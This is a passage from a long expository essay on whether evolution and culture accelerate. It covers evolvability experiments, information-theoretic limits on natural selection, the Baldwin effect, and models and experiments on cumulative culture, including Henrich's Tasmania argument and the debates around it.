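They then moved the evolved programs to a new environment with 127 unfamiliar tasks. Among programs that had evolved with a fixed mutation rate, those from the switching environment did no better than the rest. Their many useful mutants helped only with the old problem. When the mutation rate had also evolved, descendants of programs from the switching environment learned about 42 tasks, compared with 30 for descendants of the original ancestor. The same differences appeared when the researchers gave the evolved mutation rates to programs from the fixed-rate runs. Familiar and unfamiliar problems therefore required different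 kinds of evolvability, and the kind that helped with unfamiliar problems was a higher mutation rate.

These organisms reproduce without sex and cannot sense their surroundings, and the rewards prevented any program from doing well in both environments. The choice of environments may also matter, since a 2025 study, as reported by the University of Vermont, found that researchers need to try several comparable environments before they can judge how evolvable a system is.

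### The by-product objection

Sceptics accept that some organisms evolve more readily than others but doubt that selection is the reason. Paul Sniegowski and Helen Murphy (2006) stressed that a trait can increase evolvability without having evolved for that purpose. Michael Lynch (2007) argued that mutation and chance can produce modular genes, duplicate genes and other features that look like aids to evolution, especially in small populations, where selection is weak. Duplicate genes are a good example, because they arise by accident during DNA repair and recombination. Draghi and Wagner (2008) added that biologists still lacked the theoretical tools to measure and compare organisms' evolvability rigorously, which made the dispute hard to settle.

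One reply is that a mutation can raise fitness and evolvability together, so that ordinary selection preserves it. Andreas Wagner describes an experiment, published in 2020, in which he and his colleagues evolved a protein that glows yellow. For four rounds of mutation and selection, they kept only the brightest 20% of cells in some populations, every cell that glowed yellow in others, and all cells in the rest. Then they selected all the populations for green light. Those that had been under strong selection for yellow evolved green fastest. Some of their mutations helped the protein fold properly, which made it brighter immediately and let it tolerate more mutations later. This tolerance accounted for more than 75% of each mutation's benefit to adaptation.

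Wagner concludes that better evolvability was more than a by-product of higher fitness. But the experiment doesn't fully resolve the sceptics' doubts, because nobody selected for green in the first four rounds, so the head start towards green was still a side effect of selection for yellow.

Wagner and Altenberg describe another possible route, gene duplication. Duplication keeps adding genes with varied effects, and the genes most likely to last are those that alter a trait in need of change while disturbing little else. Simulations of this process produced modular genomes, even though selection favoured only genes that were useful at the time.

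The *Pseudomonas* experiment provides stronger evidence that selection can favour evolvability. The early mutations that made the gene unstable spread because each produced the right form at the time, so the instability was a by-product. But the resulting lineages differed in their chances of making the next switch, and selection among them then favoured the more evolvable ones. The sceptics may still be right about most features that help organisms evolve, because few have been tested so directly.

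The law of accelerating returns depends less on how evolvability originated than on whether it keeps rising. Evolvability can speed up evolution equally well whether it arose as a by-product or an adaptation. But if it rises only by accident, there is no reason to expect it to keep rising.

### Whether the gains compound

These experiments show that evolvability can evolve, and selection can improve it step by step where the same challenges recur. Kurzweil's feedback loop also requires each gain in evolvability to make further gains easier. The unstable sequence in *Pseudomonas* had this property, since each extra copy made further slips more likely. But in the main experiment, all the lineages that gained extra copies returned to a single copy from time to time. Barnett and colleagues think this was partly because the populations were large enough to produce the required form without extreme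 mutation rates. The number of copies rose further only when the researchers made the task harder.

The bacteria's gain was also narrow. *Biological Evolvability* quotes a stricter definition from Altenberg's 1994 work, in which evolvability is the ability to produce variants "fitter than any yet existing". Switching between two old forms doesn't meet that standard, but some of the bacteria's other changes do. When mat-builders switched through the unstable sequence, 21% of the switches came with additional mutations, compared with 6% of their other switches. Lineages that switched early had more time to adapt in other respects, and two of these additional mutations together raised the fitness of mat-builders by about 40%. Faster switching therefore sped up other adaptation, but Barnett and colleagues didn't show that it made the lineages still more evolvable.

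A population can also use up the beneficial mutations available to it. *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations* found that when *E. coli* began producing previously rare kinds of mutation, the share of mutations that were beneficial rose immediately. This suggests that ordinary *E. coli* has already used many of its common beneficial mutations. Changing the kinds of mutation a population produces can make new beneficial mutations available, but these may run out too.

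Evidence from longer periods is less direct. Pélabon and colleagues cite studies in which populations with more variation diverged faster, over periods of up to hundreds of thousands of years. This links evolvability to the pace of evolution but doesn't show that evolvability has increased. Wagner and Altenberg cite a trend that the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij described in the 1970s, in which groups that appear later in the fossil record have more aspects of their shape that can vary independently. This trend is the best sign here of a long-term rise in evolvability, but it concerns the range of possible forms, not how quickly new ones appeared.

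## How fast natural selection and learning brains take in information

Biologists also measure evolution in bits, by estimating how much information selection adds to a genome in each generation. This lets us compare how fast genes and brains take in information. For Kurzweil's feedback loop to work, however, brains would have to make a lineage evolve faster as well as learn quickly.

### Bits per generation

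In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), the Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura defined genetic information as improbability. Suppose one individual in 1,024 carries a useful variant of a gene. By chance alone, the variant would have a 1 in 1,024 probability of eventually spreading to the whole population. If selection makes that outcome certain, the genome gains log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits.

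A species gains this information only if individuals without the variant leave fewer offspring. The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane had shown that the total number of these "selective deaths" does not depend on the strength of selection, since weaker selection only spreads them over more generations. Kimura pointed out that this total, known as Haldane's cost, is exactly the information gained, as *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) explains. A species can sustain only so many selective deaths per generation, which limits how many bits it can gain.

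Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, expressed the limit as *H* = *L*/ln 2, where *H* is the gain in bits per generation and *L* is the fitness a population loses while better variants replace worse ones. He estimated *L* at 0.199, which gives 0.29 bits per generation. He reckoned this would add up to about 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes, over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period. The estimate is shaky because it relies on a hypothesis that evolution minimises the total loss of fitness, and the 500-million-year total also assumes roughly one generation a year.

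In 1995 Robert Worden proposed a similar limit on how fast the information expressed in any part of an organism can increase, typically a small fraction of a bit per generation. He thought this limit had important consequences for the evolution of the human mind. At a tenth of a bit per generation, for example, the human lineage would have added only about 3 kilobytes in the roughly 240,000 generations since it split from the chimpanzee lineage.

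### Why sex may raise the limit

The physicist David MacKay argued in 1999, and again in a 2003 textbook, that such limits are far too low for species that reproduce sexually. In his model, a genome has *G* positions, each with a good or a bad variant, and fitness is the number of good variants. Parents produce twice as many children as the population can hold, and the fitter half survive.

Without sex, each child is a copy of one parent with a few new mutations. Keeping the better half of the children amounts to one yes-or-no choice, so the population gains at most about one bit per generation.

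Sex gives selection much more variation to act on. Suppose *G* is 10,000 and half the variants are good at the start. Two parents then typically differ at 5,000 positions. A child inherits either parent's variant at random at each of these positions, and typically ends up with about 35 more or fewer good variants than the parents' average. If the fitter half of the children survive, the next generation averages roughly 30 more good variants than the last.

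The gain shrinks as parents become more alike, but in MacKay's equations every position is good after about 250 generations, an average of 40 bits per generation. An asexual population gaining one bit per generation would need 10,000 generations. In general, MacKay finds that a sexual population can gain information at a rate of the order of √*G* bits per generation, which here is 100.

Worden objects that fitness in real organisms is never a simple sum of separate contributions, and that MacKay's result therefore applies to no actual form of life. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, avoid this assumption. They compare the possible outcomes of evolution with and without selection. The more selection narrows the range of outcomes, the more information it has added. They prove that the gain per generation cannot exceed

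*kNC*,

where *N* is the population size and *C* measures, in bits, how much fitness varies between individuals. The factor *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents.

This ceiling is *N* times higher than the limits of Kimura and Worden, who had ignored chance. When selection is strong, much of it goes into making a variant spread quickly, which adds nothing to the final result. If only carriers of the variant can breed, it takes over in one generation, but every bit requires the full amount of selection. When selection is weak, variants spread mostly by chance and selection only slightly improves their odds, so each bit requires far less selection. The effect on any one gene is tiny, but thousands of genes can each contribute a little.

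For humans, Hledík and colleagues assume an effective population of 10,000 and a *C* of 0.03. This gives an upper limit of 600 bits per generation, about 2,000 times Kimura's estimate. At that rate, selection could fill a tenth of the genome's capacity in a million generations. They doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

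Mutation also removes information from a genome. In one simulation by Hledík and colleagues, a population of 40 individuals with 1,000 genes needed very little selection to maintain 88 bits against mutation, with each gene holding less than a tenth of a bit. Without recombination (the mixing of the parents' genes), a population can maintain only about ln(*N*)/μ bits, where *N* is the population size and μ is the mutation rate, however strong the selection.

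This difference had already appeared in a blog post, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. The post argued for strict limits on what selection can achieve, but an addendum reports that a simulation of a sexual population did not match them. In a rewritten version of the program, halving the mutation rate quadrupled the information that selection could maintain. The formula of Hledík and colleagues gives the same relation when mutations are frequent.

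Michael McDonald, Daniel Rice and Michael Desai (2016) tested how sex affects adaptation by letting six populations of yeast mate every 90 generations while twelve others reproduced only asexually. After about 1,000 generations, the sexual populations had gained significantly more fitness. DNA sequencing of four populations of each kind showed that the asexual ones gained less because beneficial mutations in different cells competed with each other, and harmful mutations spread when they shared a genome with a beneficial one. Sex separated beneficial mutations from harmful ones, and the researchers found no harmful mutation that had taken over a sexual population.

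Sex does not always speed up adaptation. A later experiment on yeast with two sets of chromosomes found no detectable difference in how fast they adapted to a fluctuating environment. Neither experiment measured bits, so MacKay's square root is still a theoretical result. But sex can clearly speed up adaptation in some conditions by changing how organisms mix their DNA, without any new information carrier.

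### What brains add within a lifetime

By Landauer's estimate, described earlier, people remember about 2 bits for every second they spend studying something. At that rate, a person takes in 600 bits in five minutes, as much as the human genome could gain in a generation under the generous assumptions of Hledík and colleagues. The bits aren't equivalent, since selection adds information that affects survival, whereas a person can remember useless facts. Still, the gap is large enough to support the claim that learning changes an animal's own behaviour faster than selection does. A rat that falls ill after eating a new food can avoid it from then on, while an inborn aversion would take many generations to spread.

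Such lessons usually die with the animal, so learning can speed up biological evolution only by affecting which genes survive.

### The Baldwin effect

In 1896 the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested how a learned behaviour could become innate without offspring inheriting what their parents had learned. Animals that can learn a useful behaviour are more likely to survive, and those born with part of it learn the rest sooner and leave more offspring. Over many generations, genes may come to specify what each animal once had to learn. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect.

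In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987), Hinton and Nowlan tested the idea in a simulation. Each organism had a neural network with 20 possible connections and a gene for each, which could be 1 (connection present), 0 (absent) or ? (left to learning). Only one of the 1,048,576 possible networks was useful, and a network with 19 correct connections was no better than one with none. We can take the useful network to be the one with all 20 connections present.

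Each of the 1,000 organisms had 1,000 learning trials. In each trial, an organism set all its ? connections at random, and it stopped if it found the right network. An organism born with the right network had a fitness of 20, and one that never found it had a fitness of 1. Those that learned it had a fitness in between, which was higher the sooner they found it.

The table gives the average fitness that follows from these rules for an organism with no 0 genes.

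| Number of ? genes | Combinations to try | Chance of success in 1,000 trials | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | almost 100% | 19.4 |
| 0 | 1 | born with it | 20 |

Without learning, every row except the last would have a fitness of 1, and selection could not favour an organism that was nearly right. With learning, fitness rises gradually as organisms get closer to the right network. In the simulation, the 0 genes disappeared well before the 50th generation, after the population had produced fewer than 50,000 organisms. Random search would have needed about a million to find the network. Hinton and Nowlan concluded that a learning trial can be almost as useful to evolution as producing and testing a new organism.

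They also reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem, and argued that even if the right genotype appeared, mating would break it up before it could spread. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari, 2014) showed that the genotype can spread despite mating. When an organism with all 20 correct genes mates with a random partner, about one child in 19 inherits the full set. With a fitness of 20 it has 20 children, so on average slightly more than one inherits the full set, and the genotype spreads. In simulations with 1,000 organisms that could not learn, the right genotype took over in 14 of 100 runs, in fewer than 150 generations.

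Learning is therefore not essential, even in a problem that Hinton and Nowlan designed to be extremely hard without it. But the learners succeeded quickly, while there were only 14 successes in 100 without learning, so the simulation does support a speed-up on this kind of problem. It is unclear whether nature poses such problems. Hinton and Nowlan wrote that the effect would be of little interest to biologists who believe that evolution can usually proceed by gradual improvement. The effect also requires a stable environment and an animal that can recognise success when it happens by chance.

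### How learning can slow genetic change

The last two rows of the table show that learning can slow genetic change when it lets worse genotypes catch up, because the differences in fitness become smaller. An organism with five ? genes is 97% as fit as one born with the right network, so selection against the last few ? genes is weak. Many of them remained in the population in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation.

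Ingo Paenke, Tadeusz Kawecki and Bernhard Sendhoff (2009) worked out a general rule for populations climbing a fitness slope. Learning speeds up evolution if it raises the fitness of the better genotypes by a larger proportion than that of the worse ones, and slows it down if it does the reverse. For example, suppose two genotypes have fitnesses of 10 and 12 without learning. If learning raises them to 15 and 24, the better genotype's advantage grows from 20% to 60%. If it raises them to 19 and 20, the advantage falls to about 5%.

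The effect of flexibility on the speed of evolution also depends on the shape of the fitness landscape. *The Baldwin effect under multi-peaked fitness landscapes* (Saito, Ishihara and Kaneko, 2012) models organisms whose traits vary at random around the value set by their genes, a simpler kind of flexibility than learning. This variation averages out fitness over nearby traits, which lowers the peaks and raises the valleys. In earlier models with one smooth peak, such flexibility slowed evolution because it made the climb less steep. With many peaks, it makes the valleys easier to cross, so the population moves between peaks faster. It also lowers average fitness, and with too much variation the population cannot stay on a peak.

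The amount of learning also affects how fast genes improve. In *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, Keesing and Stork (1990) evolved networks to recognise patterns and found that their genes improved fastest with an intermediate amount of learning, and slowly with none or a great deal. *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* reports a Baldwin effect in simulated animals whose bodies evolved while their brains learned to move. Later generations had bodies that made movement easier to learn. The study attributes such effects to the disadvantages of learning, since an animal that is slow to learn to walk is more likely to die young.

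Evidence from living animals is scarce, and Santos and colleagues saw no clear case of the Baldwin effect in nature. In the laboratory, Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki (2004) selected fruit flies for where they laid their eggs, and let some populations learn which of two fruit media was better. Learning sped up the evolution of an inborn preference for one fruit and slowed it for the other. Both effects in the models can therefore occur in real animals, even within one species.

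### Do larger-brained animals evolve faster?

Jeff Wyles, Joseph Kunkel and Allan Wilson (1983) proposed another way for brains to speed up evolution, called behavioural drive. When animals take up a new habit and others copy it, the whole group faces new selection pressures. For example, in the twentieth century, British tits learned to open milk bottles and drink the cream. Had the habit lasted long enough, selection might have favoured beaks better suited to opening bottles. Wyles and colleagues argued that body shape had changed faster in groups with relatively large brains, such as songbirds and primates, than in frogs.

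Later studies of birds mostly agree. Nektaria Nicolakakis, Daniel Sol and Louis Lefebvre (2003) found that groups with more reported new ways of feeding had more species. Sol and Trevor Price (2008) found that families with large brains for their body size had evolved a wider range of body sizes. Ferran Sayol and colleagues (2019) compared more than 1,900 species and found that lineages with relatively large brains had diversified faster.

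These are correlations, and a high diversification rate doesn't have to mean fast adaptation. The rate is the number of new species minus the number that die out, so flexible behaviour would also raise it merely by helping birds survive. Flexible birds may also reach more islands and new habitats, where separated populations turn into new species.

Behaviour can also protect animals from selection. Raymond Huey, Paul Hertz and Barry Sinervo (2003) called this behavioural inertia and illustrated it with lizards, which can move between sun and shade instead of evolving a new tolerance for heat or cold. Martha Muñoz and Jonathan Losos (2018) found that a single habit slowed the evolution of one trait and sped up that of others in a lizard from the mountains of Hispaniola. At high altitude, the lizards perch on warm boulders instead of trees. Their tolerance of heat has hardly changed as a result,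 but life among the boulders has favoured flatter heads and shorter hind legs.

Brains clearly let animals adapt within a lifetime, but the evidence that they speed up biological evolution is modest. The best evidence comes from birds, though the cause of the correlation there remains uncertain, and neither the models nor the experiments support a general speed-up. If brains helped the next information carrier arrive sooner, the more direct route was through animals copying what others had learned.

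## How human culture accumulates and loses knowledge

Kurzweil's feedback loop can work in culture only if people keep earlier discoveries and use them to make new ones. Human groups often do this, but they also forget useful skills, sometimes for thousands of years.

### What makes culture cumulative

Cumulative culture is socially learned knowledge that improves over generations beyond what one individual could invent alone. Because researchers use the term in different ways, Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, proposed four core criteria:

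- An individual or group changes its behaviour.
- Others learn the new behaviour socially.
- The new behaviour improves performance, for example by making a blade sharper or a route shorter.
- These steps repeat, so that performance keeps improving.

Their list leaves out the condition that no individual could have invented the result alone. That condition is hard to test in humans, because every participant has already spent a lifetime learning from others.

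Mesoudi and Thornton add five features that they find only in humans. Some skills depend on earlier ones, as calculus depends on arithmetic. Traditions branch into separate lines, and people combine ideas from different lines. People also find new uses for old inventions, as when shipbuilders hung rudders on iron hinges designed for castle doors. Inventions also create new goals, as cars did for makers of rubber tyres.

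The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared the accumulation of culture to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns only one way. Copying has to be accurate enough to preserve each improvement until someone adds another, and the accuracy needed depends on the skill. According to *Cumulative Culture* (Derex, 2026), people can improve simple tools by looking at the finished object, without seeing anyone make it. They also don't always need to understand why a tool works, as long as they copy the versions that work best.

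### How many people it takes to keep a skill

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, worked out when copying errors outweigh improvements. In his model, *N* learners all try to copy the most skilled person in the population. A typical learner ends up worse than that person by an amount α, which is larger for skills that are hard to copy. Results vary between learners by an amount that depends on β, and a few lucky learners surpass the person they copied. The average skill *z* then changes in each generation by

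Δ*z* = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

In the formula, the best of *N* people is on average β ln *N* above the population's average, and the learners who copy that person end up on average α − 0.577β below the best. The 0.577 comes from the distribution Henrich chose, which has a long tail of unusually good results. Average skill improves if β ln *N* is greater than α − 0.577β.

If α is 8 and β is 1, the best of 4,000 learners is 8.29 above average and the copiers fall 7.42 below the best, so average skill rises by 0.87 per generation. With 800 learners, the best is only 6.68 above average, so average skill falls by 0.74 per generation. The two distances are equal at about 1,670 learners, and average skill declines in populations smaller than that.

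| α/β | Learners who surpass the person they copy | Population below which the skill decays |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 55 | 31 |
| 6 | 1 in 400 | 230 |
| 8 | 1 in 3,000 | 1,670 |
| 9 | 1 in 8,100 | 4,550 |

A fall in population can therefore destroy hard skills while easy ones keep improving. Lost skills may not return, because even if someone reinvents one, the next generation copies it badly and it fades again.

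Progress does not accelerate by itself in this formula. If *N* stays the same, average skill rises by the same amount each generation, which is slower than exponential growth. A larger population increases that amount, but only in proportion to the logarithm of *N*.

### What the Tasmanians lost

Henrich designed the model to explain Tasmania, the smallest of Kremer's isolated regions. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, long before rising seas cut the island off. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including nets, string bags and multipronged fishing spears.

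The best evidence of decline comes from bone tools. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago, as do fish bones at about the same time. Europeans later reported that Tasmanians found the idea of eating fish disgusting. Meanwhile, stone tools improved slightly, which fits the prediction that easier skills survive.

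The archaeologist Rhys Jones estimated that about 4,000 people lived in Tasmania at the time of contact. Henrich left out children, older adults and one sex (since men and women did different work), and estimated that about 800 people were learning any given skill. In the model, a group of that size can sustain skills with a ratio α/β of up to about 7.3.

He also considered whether the tools were not worth making in such a climate. The people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a colder place with similar food, yet they fished, sewed skin capes, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. Their population was at least twice as large, and they kept in touch with groups to the north.

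Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the history and the model. They point out that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians kept weaving baskets and building waterproof shelters, which is harder. Vaesen and colleagues also list seaworthy bark canoes among the difficult things Tasmanians made, while Henrich describes crude rafts that women sometimes pulled along by swimming.

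The objection about bone points is serious because in Henrich's model the hardest skills should be lost first. Many of the other missing tools may never have existed in Tasmania. If mainland Australians invented them after the seas rose, the contrast suggests that a large population invents more, but it doesn't show that a small one loses skills. Even the evidence that Tasmanians once fished is uncertain, since the fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals. Henrich replies that seal bones continue in the record after fish bones stop.

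### The dispute over population and toolkits

The model's result depends on whom people copy. Vaesen and colleagues report that population size makes no difference if children copy only a parent, or if everyone copies the most common behaviour. Studies of small societies suggest that parents do much of the teaching. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that people typically learn from their parents first and later switch to someone more successful. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters. Henrich had already calculated in his original paper that mixing the two kinds of learning slows the change but leaves the critical population size the same.

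*Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2019) makes a different objection, that the model needs implausibly high levels of skill. In the worked example, the best of 4,000 learners is about 6.5 standard deviations above average, whereas the best of 4,000 people on a normal curve would be only about 3.6 above. Henrich got the same pattern with another long-tailed distribution, but a normal curve has a much thinner tail.

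Researchers have also compared the toolkits of real societies. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause of toolkit complexity. Two linked larger populations to more complex toolkits, one among 10 groups in Oceania and the other among 45 small food-producing societies. The other six found no such link, and in four of them only environmental risk was linked to complexity. People who face a high risk of going hungry may need more specialised tools.

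Henrich and colleagues object that these studies counted the wrong people. In the theory, *N* is the number of people who share information, which can be far larger than a village or language group. Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures*, add that risk could explain why people want complex tools, while population size limits what they can maintain, so both explanations could be true. Without a measure of how many people share information, the comparisons that support the theory are no more reliable than those that don't, so the evidence from toolkits doesn't settle the question.

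### Group size in the laboratory

In a 2013 experiment, Maxime Derex and colleagues controlled who could learn from whom by putting 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes how each student watched a video showing how to make a tool, then drew arrowheads or fishing nets in a computer game over 15 rounds. The net was the harder task. Between rounds, students could see others' scores and choose one person's design to study. Tools in larger groups were less likely to get worse and more likely to improve.

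Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had performed worse. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, responded by estimating that a person alone would have an 80% chance of drawing only arrowheads in the last round. The table compares the results with what would be expected if each person independently had that chance.

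| Group size | Groups where nobody drew the net in the last round | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 of 15 (53%) | 64% |
| 4 | 5 of 12 (42%) | 41% |
| 8 | 2 of 12 (17%) | 17% |
| 16 | 1 of 12 (8%) | 3% |

The figures match closely, so large groups kept the net mainly because they had more people who might draw it. Their members were not clearly better at drawing it. Larger numbers are still an advantage, since a skill survives as long as someone has it.

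Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) varied how many people each participant could learn from. In their first experiment, participants tried to reproduce a target image with unfamiliar editing software, then passed on what they had learned. Over ten generations of participants, those who could learn from five predecessors improved, as *Using Experimental Research Designs to Explore the Scope of Cumulative Culture* also reports, while those with only one did not. The second experiment began with people trained to tie complex knots. Skill declined faster among participants with one predecessor than among those with five. By the last generation of both experiments, everyone with five predecessors outperformed everyone with one.

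Having more people to learn from can help even when none of them is outstanding. In Kempe and Mesoudi (2014), *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, participants worked on jigsaw puzzles after seeing either one or three half-finished attempts from the previous generation. The number of pieces placed rose over the generations only among participants who saw three attempts, apparently because they combined what different people had solved.

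The largest of these group-size experiments found the opposite. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019), 543 students made paper planes after studying one, two or four planes from the previous generation. Over eight generations, flight distance rose by 1.21 metres in the chains where students saw one plane, rose by 0.22 metres with two, and fell by 0.23 metres with four. The students had to study every plane, good or bad, and those who saw more planes copied them less accurately. People working alone improved by 1.38 metres, but they had eight attempts each and the others had one.

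These results are compatible if the benefit of a large group depends on being able to choose whom to copy. *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning* supports this explanation with a much larger sample of 3,450 people, who looked for ways to sort a hidden sequence of numbers and passed their methods on over 12 generations. Complex methods survived when participants could choose their teachers and often died out when they could not.

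More contact isn't always better, however. Derex and Mesoudi describe models and an experiment in which well-connected groups settled on similar solutions and had little left to combine, while partly separated groups kept more variety and eventually did better. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar loss of variety outside the laboratory. Over 14 years of contests in which programmers could copy each other's entries, successful small changes outnumbered successful large ones 16 to 1, and entries became more alike as each contest went on. A new information carrier that puts everyone in touch could therefore spread good ideas faster but leave fewer different ideas to combine.

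### Steady growth, bursts and losses

Henrich's model follows one skill, while other models count the skills or ideas in a population, and their predictions depend on where new ideas come from. In 2008, Magnus Enquist and colleagues tried to explain why counts of things such as musical works and scientific discoveries have grown exponentially. They argued that copying alone can't produce this growth, and that existing culture must also help people create more of it.

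For example, suppose a population invents 20 things per generation and forgets 10% of what it has. Its culture levels off at 200 items, where it forgets as many things as it invents. If existing culture also inspires new inventions equal to 15% of the total, gains exceed losses at every size, and the total eventually grows by about 5% per generation. Assuming that these extra inventions are proportional to existing culture is the same as assuming a feedback exponent of 1. Mesoudi and Thornton note that models in which people combine existing traits often produce exponential growth as well.

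The historical counts are weaker evidence than they seem. *Complexity and technological evolution* argues that a rising number of "outstanding contributions" to science doesn't show that knowledge has become more complex.

Oren Kolodny, Nicole Creanza and Marcus Feldman (2015) built a model that can produce either exponential growth or sudden bursts. Rare inventions, which they call lucky leaps, make a whole set of related tools possible, and people can also combine tools from different sets. If leaps are rare enough, long quiet periods separate the bursts. Knowledge can also be lost just as suddenly. When only a small group such as healers knows a set of skills, an accident to that group can wipe out the whole set, and a change of environment can make many tools useless at once. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a model in which specialisation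 lets a population know more but makes that knowledge more vulnerable when the population shrinks.

*Greater than the sum of its parts?* extends the model to several populations whose cultures mix, and shows that contact between them can also set off a burst. Like the TAP equation, these models can therefore produce a burst without a new information carrier.

*Game-Changing Innovations* comes closest to the theory behind Kurzweil's law. In its model, some inventions change the conditions under which culture evolves, for example by increasing the food supply or improving how people pass on knowledge. Each of these inventions raises the population to a new level of culture. Because larger populations innovate more in these models, an invention that feeds more people also shortens the expected wait for the next major one. This provides an explicit mechanism for the succession claim, but it works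 through population growth, as in Kremer's model, and would apply to farming as much as to writing.

### When stone tools show accumulation

Paige and Perreault needed a baseline to date the start of accumulation from their counts of toolmaking steps, described earlier. They estimated how complex tools can become without cumulative culture, using the tools of other primates, experiments with inexperienced human stoneworkers and flakes struck at random. Ancient toolmaking clearly exceeded this baseline only after about 600,000 years ago.

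Other researchers give similar dates. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the earliest evidence between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, when people began fixing stone points to wooden shafts. Attaching a point requires an adhesive, and the technique is very hard to learn just by watching. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* cites handaxes from the end of the same early toolmaking period as evidence of accumulation. Their makers had used them as blocks from which to strike carefully planned flakes.

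The date of 600,000 years ago is best read as the latest likely start of cumulative culture. Earlier toolmakers may have refined a technique without adding steps, which would satisfy Mesoudi and Thornton's core criteria but not raise the count. They may also have improved objects made of wood or hide, which rarely survive.

The date also matches Colagè and d'Errico's estimate that people could explain things openly by at least 600,000 years ago, which would fit the idea that better communication started the ratchet. But researchers infer early teaching largely from how hard the tools were to make, so the two dates aren't independent. Larger populations or larger brains could also explain the change.

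### Other animals and open-ended culture

Some animals meet all four core criteria. Mesoudi and Thornton describe an experiment by Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro in which a homing pigeon flew the same route 12 times alone, then 12 times with an inexperienced partner. The researchers then replaced the more experienced bird with another newcomer and continued for five generations. The final routes were shorter than those of pigeons that had always flown alone or with the same partner.

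The evidence from primates is more mixed. Chimpanzees sometimes switch to a better technique after watching others, but neither chimpanzees nor capuchin monkeys built on their groupmates' solutions to a three-stage puzzle. *Cumulative culture in nonhumans* makes a case that the Japanese macaques of Koshima, known for washing sweet potatoes, have cumulative culture. It notes that an earlier review, which required behaviour to grow more complex and to exceed what one individual could invent, found no animal that qualified.

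Bumblebees have since met at least part of that stricter test. Alice Bridges and colleagues (2024) trained some bees to open a two-step puzzle box, and other bees learned the solution from them. Bees without a trained demonstrator failed to open the box, even when given up to 24 days. But the experimenters had supplied the solution, so the study showed that bees can copy a behavior they don't invent alone. It didn't show that they can build one up over generations.

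Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman (2024) concluded from cases like these that accumulation and accurate copying do not set human culture apart. They also considered kinds of inheritance that don't involve learning. For example, a young leafcutter ant queen takes some of her mother's fungus to start a new colony, and over millions of years the farmed fungus has become different from its wild relatives. They consider human culture distinctive because it is open-ended, with no apparent limit to the kinds of things people can invent and pass on.

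Derex, in his 2026 overview, still considers the animal cases controversial because they lack a sustained rise in complexity. Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Both sides distinguish the pigeons' shorter routes from human progress from stone flakes to spacecraft. A pigeon's route can't become shorter than a straight line, so its improvement has to stop. In *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, Derex distinguishes improving things that use the same natural phenomena from learning to exploit new ones. Archers can keep refining the bow, for example, but a gun relies on a different phenomenon, the chemistry of explosives.

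Open-endedness helps explain why human culture has not run out of improvements, but it doesn't require them to come faster. Open-endedness also makes culture harder to learn. A student has to master arithmetic before calculus, and every later addition leaves more to learn. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* treats this growing difficulty as a limit on accumulation, because people who spend longer learning what is already known have less time to add to it.

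## How much faster culture changes than genes

Culture does not always change faster than genes. Japanese smiths made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years, whereas Darwin's finches on the Galápagos Islands change measurably in body shape from one year to the next. To find out whether culture or genes generally change faster, researchers need to measure both kinds of change in the same unit and over equal lengths of time.

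### Darwins and haldanes

The darwin measures proportional change per million years:

rate in darwins = (ln *x*₂ − ln *x*₁) / Δ*t*,

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the average sizes of a trait at the start and the end, and Δ*t* is the time between them in millions of years. A trait that grows by a factor of e (about 2.718) in a million years has a rate of one darwin. The haldane instead measures change in standard deviations per generation, which relates the change to how much individuals already differ.

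Suppose the average arrowhead in a region lengthens from 30 to 33 millimetres in 200 years. The natural logarithm of 33/30 is 0.095, and 200 years is 0.0002 million years, so the rate is about 477 darwins. If arrowhead length has a standard deviation of 3 millimetres, the average has changed by one standard deviation in ten human generations of 20 years, a rate of 0.1 haldanes.

Haldanes are hard to calculate for artefacts because archaeologists often don't report standard deviations and it is unclear how long a generation of arrowheads lasts. Most comparisons of cultural and biological rates of change therefore start from darwins.

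### Why short intervals make change look fast

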